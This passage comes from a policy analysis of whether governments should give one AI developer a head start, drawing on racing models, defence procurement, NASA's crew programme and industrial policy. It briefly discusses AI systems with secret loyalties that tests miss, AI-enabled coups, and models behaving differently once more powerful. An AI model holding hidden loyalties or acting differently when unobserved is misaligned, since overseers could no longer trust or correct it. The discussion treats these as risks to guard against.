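Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that beyond a critical number of firms, firms race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner, a disaster costs every firm 100, and whoever wins has a 40 per cent chance of success and a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Winning is worth 40 − 60 = −20 on average. But if a rival will build the system anyway, standing aside is worth −60, because the firm faces the same chance of disaster with no chance of the prize. The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but it would rather build it first than let a rival do so.

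Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. With fewer firms than the critical number, it also makes a disaster less likely once AGI arrives, but with more firms it makes one more likely. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, Wioletta Dziuda recommends limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can work on both safety and capability.

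This result gives some support to a head start, but it concerns resources for every firm rather than for just one. Whoever designs the subsidy would also need to know whether the industry is above or below the critical number, because the same subsidy could do harm if they guessed wrong. Even where the subsidy helps, AGI arrives sooner, which leaves governments less time to prepare.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public developer can help in some circumstances, even though it adds a competitor. The public project might win in place of a less careful company, and UChicago Harris reports that it could also encourage private developers to be more cautious.

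Suppose private developers have a 60 per cent chance of avoiding disaster if one of them wins, and only the winner can cause one. Adding a public project with a 20 per cent chance of winning and a 95 per cent chance of being safe raises the overall chance of avoiding disaster to 67 per cent. The project would do harm only if private developers responded by cutting corners until their own chance of avoiding disaster fell below about 51 per cent. If the project is so cautious that it has only a 5 per cent chance of winning, it adds less than two percentage points, so a government would have to fund it well enough to make it a serious contender. Unlike a private company, it would not need to profit from its lead, although the politicians in charge might want other things from it.

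### Releasing early, or waiting for a rival to try

Competition can also affect when developers release a system that may be unsafe. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms can each either release in the first period or spend it testing. An early release shows whether the technology is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it is not. If only one firm releases early and its product is safe, it keeps more than half the market after its rival arrives.

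In this example, tests are perfectly accurate, and the two firms' products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 55 per cent chance that they are unsafe. A safe product earns its seller 1 per period if the seller has no competitor in the market, and an unsafe product costs its seller 1. The table gives one firm's average profit over two periods.

| What the firms do | Early firm keeps 80% of the market | Early firm keeps 60% |
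|---|---|---|
| Both test first | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Both release early | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| This firm releases early, its rival tests | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| This firm tests, its rival releases early | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Both firms earn more if both test their products first than if both release early. But if a firm that releases before its rival keeps 80 per cent of the market, each does better by releasing early whatever the other does, so both release an untested product. If it keeps only 60 per cent, both prefer to test. At an intermediate share, such as 65 per cent, each firm wants to do what the other does, and fear that the other will release early can push both into an early release that neither wants.

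A monopolist in this example would test first, because it has no rival to pre-empt and can wait for the results. This is a good argument for concentration. But the monopolist still ignores harm to others beyond its own legal liability. If customers gain three times what the company earns, its incentives match society's only when it pays a quarter of the damage. The damage from a catastrophe could easily exceed four times what any company can pay, so even a monopolist would be too willing to take the risk.

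Competition can also make firms wait longer than is best for their combined profits. If tests are poor and the products are alike, each firm would like the other to experiment on the public first. Suppose the chance of danger is 62 per cent, tests catch about 71 per cent of unsafe products, and an early firm keeps 60 per cent of the market. If one firm releases and the other watches, they earn 0.14 in total, compared with 0.07 if both wait. But the firm that releases loses 0.012 on average while the watcher earns 0.152, so neither goes first. Choi and colleagues find that this delay is usually good for society when a failure would do enormous harm to the public.

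The data and switching costs that make a lead hard to withdraw also determine how much market share an early firm keeps. If early leaders could not hold on to their customers, developers would have less reason to rush, and a monopoly would be less likely to form. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend support for open models and wider access to compute and data, which help rivals catch up. A government that wants the favoured developer's rivals to lose hope of catching up would have to restrict open models and access to compute and data instead.

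### One Western project or several

Davidson and Hadshar consider the extreme case, in which the government merges all Western AGI projects or closes all but one. Their best guess is that this would be bad because it would concentrate too much power, though they are very uncertain.

They accept that a single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but they think regulation could achieve much of the same reduction. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling compute could lengthen the American lead, but China might respond by pooling its own, and a larger American project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive. A single project would be easier to guard, but spies would try harder to break into it, so security could improve or get worse.

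A commenter on their post objected that they had missed a danger. Each project could produce either a safe or a dangerous AI system, so having more projects makes a dangerous one more likely. The commenter thought attacking humanity would be easier than defending it, so a single dangerous system could be catastrophic even after somebody else had built a safe one.

Davidson replied that one responsible company could make all the others safer, for example by finding a way to align AI and sharing it, or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to AI systems that seek power. He thought such evidence would be less likely to appear if four of today's top five companies closed. The commenter doubted that a company would share valuable discoveries with its competitors.

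Much of the disagreement is about sharing safety discoveries. Suppose each project has a 30 per cent chance of finding a reliable way to make AI safe, and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster without one. With one project, the chance of disaster is 7 per cent. With five independent projects that share their discoveries, it is also about 7 per cent, because all five fail to find a method only 17 per cent of the time. If they don't share, the chance of disaster rises to 30 per cent.

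The projects may not be independent, since most developers train similar models in similar ways. If they would all succeed or fail together, having five instead of one adds little danger but also little variety. Davidson thought that for the next few years one good project probably helps more than one bad project harms, but that this could easily reverse once AI is superhuman and can design weapons that could end the world. If he is right, anyone designing a head start should be most reluctant to reduce the number of projects now, which is also when a head start would be easiest to give.

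### What a monopoly would cost

A monopolist can charge customers more because they can't buy elsewhere. It also has less reason to sell its best systems at all. Davidson and Hadshar point out that competition pushes companies to offer better products to more people for less money. Without this pressure, the rest of the world might get worse access to the systems people need to run a business or defend themselves against the monopolist's own AI.

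If banks, hospitals and government agencies all rely on the same model, one flaw can also disrupt them all at once. Choi and colleagues cite the international AI safety report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which warns about such single points of failure. With four independent suppliers of equal size, the same flaw might affect only a quarter of users.

A government would also find it harder to regulate the company. When several developers are at the frontier, their staff understand what the leader is doing and have a commercial reason to expose bad practice. A regulator facing only one developer would have to get most of its information from that developer or its former employees. The company could also threaten to withdraw a service that the government could not replace.

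In the worst case, the people who control the company could take over the state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove the need for the many people whose cooperation a coup has always required. Soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order, but an AI workforce might be loyal to one person. AI systems might also have secret loyalties that tests miss. Forethought's summary of the argument, *AI-enabled coups*, lists the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as most likely to attempt such a coup, and warns that it could happen even in an established democracy.

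The danger also grows if only a few people can use the most powerful systems, and a head start increases that danger even when the favoured developer behaves well. A careful developer keeps a new model inside the company while testing it. For those months, a small group has exclusive use of the most capable AI in the world, and a longer lead allows that period to last longer. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that developers share frontier systems with several outside parties and audit those systems for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which a government could not do if its favoured developer had driven the others out of the market.

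Readers of the argument replied that such a coup might also hand power to the AI. The plotters would have to trust their systems completely and could not easily use other people to check them. If so, a designer who accepts more concentration to reduce the risk of misaligned AI may reintroduce some of that risk.

### AT&T and the limits of compulsory licensing

A duty to license would let rivals use what the leader has built. The best-measured example is the 1956 settlement of a US antitrust case against the Bell System, the telephone monopoly owned by AT&T. Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones, but it kept its telephone business and equipment factories.

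Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's patents. They compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents owned by other companies, which the settlement did not affect. Over the first five years, citations by other companies rose by 17 per cent, or about 1,000, according to VoxEU's *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation*. Watzinger and colleagues estimated that the extra patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money. Start-ups accounted for much of the increase.

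However, Watzinger and colleagues found this lasting rise in innovation only outside telecommunications. In other industries, Bell had owned useful patents without selling products, so a free licence removed the main obstacle for newcomers. In telephone equipment, newcomers could use Bell's inventions but still had to sell to a market dominated by Bell, which made its own equipment. Bell remained the monopolist until the government broke it up in 1984.

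If the comparison carries over, requiring a favoured AI developer to license its technology might help many companies build new medical or industrial products without displacing it from the frontier. Rivals at the frontier would still lack its compute, customers and staff. Creating real competitors would probably require separating the developer from the cloud company or the state contracts that keep it ahead.

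The remedy would also have to come faster in AI, where seven-year-old technology would be nearly worthless to a competitor. The government sued Bell in 1949, seven years before the settlement, and the settlement covered only the patents that Bell already had.

### Safeguards the designer could write in

Whoever designs the head start can avoid a long court case by setting conditions before granting it. Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring the leader to offer other companies cheap access to models close to its best. They would also require it to sell its rivals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model trained with ten times less effective compute than its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips.

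If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the earlier estimate, a tenfold gap is about 11 months of progress. A rival that bought the weights could therefore never be much more than 11 months behind. If AI made progress three times as fast, the limit would shrink to less than four months. Davidson and Hadshar think measures like these, if implemented well, could make it very unlikely that the leader gains enough power to dominate everyone else. But each sale would give another company a powerful model to protect from theft, so the designer would have to restrict sales to buyers with good security.

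The designer could also cap the favoured developer's profits. This would limit what its owners gain but not its power, because the company could spend the surplus on compute. A cap could also undo the head start. In the all-pay auction, a half-price subsidy and a cap that halves the value of winning would leave the two developers competing as equals. A cap on every developer would work better, because it would reduce the prize for all of them.

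If the government owned shares in the developer, taxpayers would receive part of the gains, but the government would also have a reason to protect the company. With a 20 per cent stake in a developer worth $500 billion, the government would lose $10 billion from any rule that reduced the developer's value by a tenth. An independent fund could hold the shares so that the officials who regulate the developer do not manage them, though the loss would still matter to the treasury.

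A funded competitor would protect the state against dependence on one company, which is why armed forces have long kept second suppliers in business. But the two developers' efforts could undo the calm the head start was meant to create, unless the competitor had a different aim, like the cautious public project in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

### Why an expiry date keeps rivals in the race

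An expiry date seems the simplest way to keep a head start from becoming a monopoly. It also gives rivals a reason to wait, because they will know when the advantage ends.

Suppose a rival plans ten years ahead and ignores interest. It loses $3 billion a year while the favoured developer has its advantage and expects to earn $4 billion a year afterwards. If the advantage lasts two years, the rival loses $6 billion and then earns $32 billion, so it stays in the market. If the advantage lasts eight years, the rival loses $24 billion and earns only $8 billion, so it leaves. The advantage would have to last nearly six years to drive the rival out.

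With a two-year term, the rival stays unless it thinks the chance of renewal is more than about 81 per cent. To discourage the rival by making it doubt the expiry date, the designer would have to convince almost everyone that the advantage is permanent, and an expiry date that nobody believes gives little protection against a monopoly. The rival would also leave if it expected the leader to stay ahead without help, but then the advantage would expire too late to matter.

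The favoured developer would respond to the date too. If it expects to lose its cheap compute in two years, it has a reason to use as much as possible now to build a lead that will outlast the subsidy, and to put off safety research. The designer could instead end the advantage when outside evaluators confirm that the developer has met certain safety goals. But the developer would then lose the subsidy by meeting those goals, so it would need a reward for doing so.

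Guaranteed access may be a better way to calm the race, because it leaves the loser better off instead of making winning seem impossible. In the lottery contest between two equal developers, giving the loser half as much as the winner would cut each one's spending from 0.25 to 0.125, and both would still be in business afterwards. The rule would have to set the terms in advance and apply to whichever developer won. It would also make catching up cheaper for a rival that still wanted first place, so the designer could grant access only if the rival accepted the same safety audits as the leader.

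## What defence procurement shows about favoured suppliers

Governments often end up depending on the arms supplier they once chose over its competitors. None of them was trying to make a race less intense, so their experience is only indirect evidence about head starts. But it shows which companies kept competing after a government had backed a rival, and how long the government took to change course.

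### How a buyer comes to depend on one supplier

A sole-source award is a contract that a buyer gives to one company without competing offers. A second source is a competing supplier that the buyer keeps in business to avoid depending on one firm.

A buyer can come to depend on one supplier even after a fair competition. Several companies bid to develop a weapon, and the buyer pays the winner to design it, build the tooling and train the staff. When the buyer wants more, no other company is ready to make it. According to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), contracts with at least two bidders accounted for about 54 per cent of the Pentagon's contract spending over ten years. For major weapons and equipment, the share was usually 15 to 40 per cent.

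Winning the development contract also gives a company a cost advantage, because its production costs fall with practice. If each doubling of total output cuts the cost of the next engine by 15 per cent, a company that has built 800 engines can make another for 39 per cent less than an equally skilled newcomer that has built 100.

For the same reason, adding a second supplier costs money. If two companies share an order equally, each gets half the practice, and on this learning curve the whole order costs about 18 per cent more. Competition must then cut prices by 15 per cent before the buyer saves anything. Sullivan (2007) gave Congress a similar figure for the F-35 fighter's engine in *Defense Acquisitions*, his testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending. He estimated that an equal split would add $3 billion to a production bill of $17.6 billion.

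The supplier may also own part of the design. US law generally stops the Pentagon from making a contract conditional on more than the standard rights to technical data. If the supplier paid to develop even a few components itself, the Pentagon may be unable to give a competitor a complete set of plans. The Pentagon advises its buyers to negotiate for additional rights before they pick a winner, while the bidders still have a reason to agree. Someone designing an AI head start would have the same brief opportunity to obtain licensing terms or access for evaluators.

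### The fighter-engine competition of the 1980s

In the 1970s Pratt & Whitney was the only supplier of engines for the US Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters. It had won the original contract with a technically ambitious design that took years to mature, according to *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was*. The Air Force thought the company was slow to fix reliability problems and charged too much for spare parts.

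After hearings in 1979, Congress paid for General Electric to adapt an existing engine for the F-16. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program* puts the cost at more than $376 million. The Pentagon spent another $600 million making Pratt & Whitney's engine more durable, to make it more competitive. The government therefore helped both companies, and gave more to Pratt & Whitney, the incumbent.

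From fiscal 1985 the Air Force divided its annual fighter engine order between General Electric and Pratt & Whitney. GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) found that the two proposals were comparable if one company got the whole order, but that General Electric's was better if they shared it. General Electric won 120 of the first 160 engines, although Pratt & Whitney already had an order for another 120 under its old contract. By fiscal 1990 Pratt & Whitney's share had risen from 25 to 64 per cent. Over the six years, General Electric won 795 engines and Pratt & Whitney 769.

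Neither company gave up, because a bad year still brought some orders and the next competition was only a year away. Pratt & Whitney offered improvements earlier than the Air Force had expected to get them without a competitor. The Air Force also made both companies commit to six years of fixed or maximum prices, which was unusual for a new engine.

The amount of money this saved is less clear. Sullivan reported Air Force figures for the first four years that showed savings of nearly 30 per cent on buying the engines and 21 per cent over their whole lives. These figures depend on a forecast of what the engines would otherwise have cost. *Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition* (Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues, 2012) examined the Air Force competition and a smaller one for Navy engines, and estimated savings of 11 to 18 per cent on purchases.

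In the Navy's competition, Pratt & Whitney built engines to General Electric's design. Officials told GAO that the competition made the companies somewhat more responsive but gave neither a reason to produce a better design. The Navy ended it after four years.

The effect on quality is also uncertain. A 1990 chart in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Competition Saves Money and Increases Capability* rated the first competing engines twice as good as their predecessor for reliability and maintenance. But Woolsey and colleagues found them no more reliable than two engines of the same period that had not faced such a competition. The armed forces had introduced tougher durability tests in the 1970s, and all these engines benefited. Camm and Glennan (1993), in *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, partly credit the low technical risk of modifying existing designs.

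Shared testing standards may therefore have improved reliability more than the rivalry did. This offers some support for rules that bind every AI developer.

The Air Force ended its dependence on one supplier, but it took about five years and nearly $1 billion, even though General Electric was already an experienced engine maker with a suitable design. A government that wanted to replace a favoured AI developer would probably have to act much faster.

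### The second engine for the F-35

Pratt & Whitney later supplied the engine for the F-22 fighter and based its F-35 engine, the F135, on that design. Both finalists in the competition to build the F-35 used Pratt & Whitney engines, so the company got the work without a separate engine competition.

Congress had wanted an alternative to Pratt & Whitney's engine since 1996. General Electric and Rolls-Royce developed one, the F136, which could fit the same aircraft. By 2009 Pratt & Whitney had received $7.3 billion and the General Electric and Rolls-Royce team $2.4 billion, although Pratt & Whitney's total included money for parts that both engines would use and for work on an aircraft the Pentagon had rejected.

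From 2007 the Bush and Obama administrations tried to cancel the second engine, but Congress kept funding it. Three official studies in 2007 used the same data but reached different conclusions about whether competition would save enough to cover its cost.

| Study | Saving needed to break even | Saving in earlier engine competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon cost analysts | 25.6% of purchase costs | No estimate |
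| Institute for Defense Analyses, described by Woolsey and colleagues | 40% of purchase costs, or 18% of purchase and support costs | 11–18% of purchase costs |
| GAO, presented by Sullivan | 10.3–12.3% of purchase and support costs | Up to about 20% of lifetime costs |

Much of the disagreement was about maintenance. Sullivan assumed that two types of engine would cost no more to maintain than one, and estimated the extra cost of competition at $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion. Woolsey and colleagues estimated $8.8 billion, over half of it for support, because two designs need separate spare parts, software and engineering teams. Competition could recover that much only if it also lowered the price of support. The Pentagon had rarely made companies compete for purchases and support together, so nobody had good evidence on whether competition would lower that price.

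Supporters of the second engine also worried about relying on one design. The F-35 was expected to make up 95 per cent of the American fighter force by 2035, and a single engine fault could ground every F-35. They also pointed out that the price of the F135 had risen 24 per cent by July 2009.

Robert Gates, the defence secretary, replied that only the Air Force was likely to buy both engines. Aircraft carriers had little room for two sets of parts, and European partners would probably choose one engine each. A programme official estimated that paying for the F136 out of the F-35 budget would mean buying 50 to 80 fewer aircraft over five years.

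By 2010 the Pentagon's analysis showed that the two options would cost about the same over the life of the aircraft. But the Pentagon projected that the F136 would need another $2.9 billion before competition could begin, and considered this unaffordable. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2011) criticised the department for not having done a full comparison since 2007. The department seems to have given more weight to the immediate cost than to the long-term one. This is a common difficulty with second sources, because the buyer pays for them years before they save any money.

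The Pentagon ended the F136 programme in April 2011, when the engine was almost 80 per cent complete. General Electric and Rolls-Royce continued with their own money until December, then gave up, citing uncertainty about the aircraft's schedule. Pratt & Whitney's technical lead was probably not the reason, since Woolsey and colleagues had judged it too small to put the F136 at a competitive disadvantage. The F136 had no obvious buyer once the Pentagon had withdrawn.

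Before it was cancelled, the F136 may have held down the price of Pratt & Whitney's rival engine, the F135, even though no F136s had been sold. In September 2009 the F136's makers offered a fixed price, and two weeks later Pratt & Whitney offered to reduce its own. The fourth batch of F135s reportedly cost 16 per cent less than the third. Some of that fall would have come from Pratt & Whitney's growing experience of building the engine, so the effect of competition is uncertain.

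Cancelling the F136 was also hard to reverse. The House of Representatives wanted the Pentagon to store the engines and tooling so that work could restart. The administration objected to the cost of maintaining more than 250,000 pieces of property, and the final law allowed the Pentagon to dispose of them once it had reported its plans to Congress. Storing the equipment would not have kept the team together. The Pentagon's analysts had estimated that about 200 of General Electric's military engineers could not transfer their skills to its commercial engines.

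### From 51 prime contractors to five

The end of the Cold War reduced competition across the defence industry. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, told company executives over dinner that the shrinking budget would not support them all, and a wave of mergers followed. The Department of Defense counts 51 aerospace and defence prime contractors (companies that contract directly with the government) before the consolidation and five after. Between 1990 and 2020, the number of tactical missile suppliers fell from 13 to three, builders of surface vessels from eight to two, and makers of tracked combat vehicles from three to one.

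The government accepted that fewer companies would survive and left them to decide how, rather than giving one company a head start. Companies that lost a competition often had no income to keep their designers employed until the next one, which might be many years away. Mergers also increased when defence spending fell, to $10 billion to $11 billion a year, compared with $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of growth after the attacks of September 2001.

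Defence companies left the market when there was less to win and contracts came up less often. Most AI developers expect the rewards of competing to grow, so a lead for one of them is less likely to make the others leave.

The Pentagon says studies have not found a strong correlation between consolidation and higher programme prices, though it still worries about innovation and supply. Prices may not have clearly risen because the Pentagon can often require a sole supplier to disclose its costs, which limits how much the supplier can charge. But Congress has exempted commercial products from that requirement, and a government would probably buy AI models as commercial products.

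The government has managed to stop further mergers but has not restored the old competition. In February 2022 Lockheed Martin dropped its plan to buy the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne after the Federal Trade Commission sued. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank, notes that a newcomer to submarine building would need billions of dollars for a shipyard, as well as expertise in the Pentagon's contracting bureaucracy.

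Rockets were an exception. The department's table of suppliers of expendable rockets lists only Boeing and Lockheed Martin, but by 2020 SpaceX was also launching military satellites on rockets it could partly reuse. It had grown with help from commercial customers and from NASA, which had deliberately supported more than one supplier.

### Boeing and SpaceX in NASA's commercial crew programme

NASA retired the Space Shuttle in 2011 and then depended on Russia to carry its astronauts to the International Space Station. While Russia was the only seller, it raised its prices sharply. In September 2014 NASA hired two American companies to develop and fly their own capsules, with contracts worth up to $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX.

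Boeing had decades of experience in human spaceflight, and the NASA official who made the selection considered its proposal stronger than SpaceX's. NASA agreed to pay Boeing more because Boeing had asked for a higher price, not to put it ahead. Boeing still had about 60 per cent more money than SpaceX to meet the same basic requirements.

SpaceX carried its first astronauts to the International Space Station in May 2020. Boeing's first uncrewed test flight, in December 2019, failed to reach the station, and Boeing did not fly astronauts until June 2024. On that flight, the capsule had thruster failures and helium leaks, so NASA brought it back empty. Its two astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

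Having two suppliers protected NASA from its own misjudgement. If it had chosen only one company in 2014, it would presumably have chosen Boeing, and it might have kept buying Russian seats for several more years. NASA had written the requirements, employed spaceflight experts and studied both companies for years before it chose. A government picking the most careful AI developer would have less information than NASA had.

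Boeing, the better-funded company, was also more expensive. In 2019 NASA's inspector general estimated that a seat would cost about $90 million with Boeing and $55 million with SpaceX. He criticised NASA for agreeing to pay Boeing $287 million above its fixed prices, partly to keep it in the programme. Boeing bore most of the other costs of delay and had lost more than $2 billion on the capsule by early 2025.

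Boeing stayed in the programme despite these losses. Sierra Nevada, which NASA rejected in 2014, challenged the decision unsuccessfully and then adapted its spaceplane to carry cargo. NASA could move later flights to SpaceX without ending Boeing's contract, and in November 2025 it cut Boeing's firm order from six missions to four. But with Boeing's capsule still unavailable, SpaceX had become the only American supplier. A batch of flights NASA ordered from SpaceX in 2022 cost about $72 million a seat, though inflation explains some of the increase.

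### How far the comparison applies to AI

Some writers on AI policy already use government technology programmes as models, though mostly to argue for having several developers. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer the Apollo programme to the Manhattan Project as a model. They want the government to fund technical approaches that companies neglect, in case the current ones are not the best. Benson Pham's student essay in the Hamiltonian Journal, *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, proposes a national consortium that would use competitive procurement, avoid picking commercial winners and need a new vote in Congress every five years. Neither piece examines how a government comes to depend on a supplier it has favoured. Leopold Aschenbrenner's comparison of AI companies with Boeing and Lockheed Martin raises that problem more directly,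 because both companies survived the defence industry's consolidation.

The largest difference is who buys the product. The Pentagon is often the only customer for a weapon, so it can force a company out of a contest by cancelling an order, as it did with the F136. AI developers earn most of their money from other buyers. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in 2026, the company lost business but kept its other customers. Government contracts for one AI developer would therefore discourage its rivals much less than weapons contracts do, unless the AI contracts were enormous.

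A government that buys a commercial product has less control over it. The Department of Defense warns that commercial suppliers do not normally hand over their detailed designs or let a competitor use them. A favoured AI developer would probably likewise want to keep its model weights to itself, so the government could not have another company take over the model.

Defence buyers can specify much of what they want. The Air Force could demand a certain thrust, test an engine for thousands of hours and hold its maker to a warranty. NASA could fly a capsule without a crew before risking anyone's life. AI safety has no agreed measure like thrust, and a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently once it has more power. A warranty would be of little use if a catastrophe caused more damage than the developer could pay for.

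The buyers' aims also differ, since the Air Force wanted both engine makers to work harder, whereas a head start is supposed to make rivals slow down. The Air Force's experience gives some support to each side of the debate. Pratt & Whitney won the competition for the original contract with an ambitious design that proved unreliable, and people worry that an AI race will encourage the same kind of risk. But once the company had no competitor, the Air Force found it slow to fix the faults. None of the four cases clearly shows a supplier using a secure position to be more careful. This is weak evidence about AI companies, which may fear a disaster more than an engine maker fears a breakdown, but it counts against assuming that a company with a secure lead will use it to improve safety.

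A second supplier is also much cheaper in AI than in defence, at least for now. The Air Force had to pay General Electric to develop a competing engine, and splitting an order raised the cost of each engine. AI developers raise most of their own money, and using two models does not make either much more expensive to produce. The government mainly pays for extra testing and for connecting both models to its systems. If a head start drove the other developers out, the government might have to pay to build up a new competitor from scratch.

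## What national-champion policies show about picking a leader

Under a national-champion policy, a government supports one company over its domestic competitors to help that company lead its industry. This is closer to a head start in AI than weapons procurement is, because the government intends to create a leader, while a weapons buyer may end up with one dominant supplier without wanting one. The aims still differ, because governments have backed champions to raise output, exports or market share. A champion that succeeds by those measures is evidence that a state can produce a lead (claim 2), but almost no evidence about whether the company will use that lead for safety (claim 4).

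### The economic case for a champion

Some industries have such high fixed costs that a large company has a big advantage. If designing an airliner costs $10 billion, a company that sells 1,000 of them spends $10 million per aircraft on design. If two companies each design their own and sell 500, each spends $20 million per aircraft. Costs also fall with practice, as with jet engines, so a latecomer may never catch up without help, even if it would eventually be the more efficient producer.

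A company may also create benefits that it can't charge for. Suppose a project costs $100 million, earns the company $80 million and gives other companies knowledge worth $50 million. The company will turn it down, although society would gain $30 million. A subsidy of a little over $20 million would make the project profitable for the company.

*The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024), a review of recent research, lists three standard reasons for industrial policy: such spillovers, investments that pay off only if several companies make them together, and public services that a particular industry needs, such as ports or specialised training. None of these reasons requires the government to favour a single company.

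They also recommend subsidising the specific activity that produces a spillover. In AI, safety work is one such activity, so by this reasoning a government should pay for safety work wherever it happens, instead of subsidising everything that one developer does.

Juhász and colleagues use a simple model to relate the size of a subsidy to the quality of the government. With slightly different letters, an industry's performance is

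(1 − m(1 − s))A − k·c(s)

Here A is how well the industry would perform if markets worked perfectly, m is the share of that performance lost to market failures, and s is the size of the subsidy, from 0 to 1. The cost of the subsidy, c(s), rises faster and faster as the subsidy grows, and k is higher for a less capable government.

If m is 0.3, A and k are both 1, and c(s) is s²/2, performance without a subsidy is 0.7. The best subsidy is 0.3, which raises performance to 0.745, while a subsidy of 0.6 brings it back down to 0.7. With this cost curve, doubling the best subsidy always leaves performance the same as with no subsidy, and a government half as capable should give half as much. The model leaves out the danger of a monopoly, which would be another reason for caution.

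### Picking winners and dropping losers

According to Juhász and colleagues, most objections to industrial policy are practical. Governments may not know which companies or industries to support, and companies may lobby for money that makes them richer without benefiting anyone else. A protected company may also stop trying to improve.

Juhász and colleagues argue that a government can make many mistakes as long as it stops supporting projects that fail. The US Department of Energy guaranteed loans to Solyndra, a solar company that failed, and to Tesla, which survived and became enormous. People in Chile say that a few successes, above all in salmon farming, paid for every other venture that the development agency Fundación Chile supported. But the American government kept backing Solyndra long after the company was clearly not going to be viable. Juhász and colleagues therefore recommend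 clear benchmarks, close monitoring and explicit ways to reverse course.

This answer works less well for a head start. If each company has a 20 per cent chance of success, a government that backs five independent companies has a 67 per cent chance of at least one success. A government that favours a single AI developer depends on that one company succeeding. It also has a less reliable way to judge success. A solar company that can't sell its panels at a profit has clearly failed, whereas a careless AI developer may look successful until something goes badly wrong.

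Simple comparisons between supported and unsupported industries cannot settle the argument, because support goes with poor performance whether a government is public-spirited or captured. A public-spirited government supports industries that markets neglect, which perform poorly to begin with, and a captured one may support equally weak industries because they have good lobbyists. Better studies follow the same companies or industries over time and look for differences in support that their own performance didn't cause.

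### Chinese subsidies, concentrated and spread

Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Industrial Policy and Competition*, tested whether support works better when many companies share it. They used a survey of medium and large manufacturing companies in China from 1998 to 2007, with more than 1.5 million observations. For the main analysis, they kept only companies with no foreign owners and at most a minority state share, which left about 1.07 million observations.

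Their theory starts with two capable companies that would rather work in different industries than compete. Each then faces little competition and has little reason to innovate. If the government rewards both for working in the same industry, each has to innovate to get ahead of the other. A tax break for only one of them does not bring both into the same industry, so it does less to encourage innovation.

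To measure how concentrated support was, Aghion and colleagues squared each company's share of the total and added up the squares. The result is 1 if one company receives everything and 0.25 (4 × 0.25²) if four companies receive equal amounts. Because a company's success might attract subsidies, they left out each company's own support when calculating the figure for that company.

They then looked at productivity, or how much a company produces from given amounts of labour, capital and materials. The table compares support spread evenly over many companies with support given entirely to one.

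| Form of support | Estimated gain in productivity from spreading it |
|---|---|
| Direct subsidies | 3.1 to 4.1 percentage points |
| Tax holidays | 8.6 to 10.3 points |
| Cheap loans | 5.7 to 8.5 points |

Under the assumed straight-line relationship, moving from one recipient to two equal ones brings half of the gain, and moving to four brings three quarters. Whether there is one recipient or several therefore matters much more than exactly how many there are.

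The estimate for subsidies roughly tripled, to about 10 points, when Aghion and colleagues gave more weight to support for young companies, but it did not rise when they gave more weight to support for large ones. This counts against choosing an established leader. China's policy did not follow the pattern they found most productive, since subsidies were hardly any higher in competitive industries than in others.

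The study is large and careful, but governments did not concentrate their support at random. For example, a city might give all its subsidies to one struggling employer that the local industry depends on. Leaving out each company's own subsidy reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Ordinary manufacturing also has far more companies than frontier AI, and the study measured efficiency in making existing products, which is very different from inventing new ones.

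Shared subsidies appear to raise productivity by keeping companies in competition, which a head start is meant to reduce. Concentrated support might therefore slow an industry down, as the designer of a head start wants. But it would do so by making companies less efficient, which would not necessarily make them more careful.

### South Korea's heavy-industry drive

The best-known success of industrial policy is South Korea's drive to build heavy industry between 1973 and 1979. Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, explains that the motive was mainly military. The United States had announced in 1969 that it would stop giving its Asian allies direct military support, and South Korea had no arms industry. President Park Chung-hee's government chose six industries: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. It gave them tax breaks, exemptions from import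 duties, and loans at interest rates averaging about 5 percentage points below usual.

Lane compared the targeted industries with the rest of manufacturing, year by year, relative to 1972. Output in the targeted industries grew by over 100 per cent more than in the others, and output per worker was more than 15 per cent higher. The other industries did not shrink, and Lane found no sign that they lost investment. Industries that bought steel and other targeted materials also grew. Some export gains appeared only in the 1980s, after the drive had ended.

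By these measures, the government chose well, and better than foreign experts expected. In 1969 the World Bank had helped block a Korean steel mill, concluding that the country had no comparative advantage in steel. But Korean planners could copy Japan, which had recently built up many of the same industries. A government choosing an AI developer has no such example to follow, because nobody has yet made a superhuman AI system safe.

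Lane studied whole industries, so his results do not show whether a single champion in each would have done better than several companies. He also did not count what the drive cost. The review *New Industrial Policy* finds some support for calling the drive a success, but describes the verdict on such policies as more ambiguous once their unintended consequences are included.

Park's intelligence chief assassinated him in 1979, and the next government dismantled the programme as part of wider reforms. The gains lasted, which suggests that support had not ended too early, but the planners deserve little credit for the timing, which was accidental.

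### How long the gains from support last

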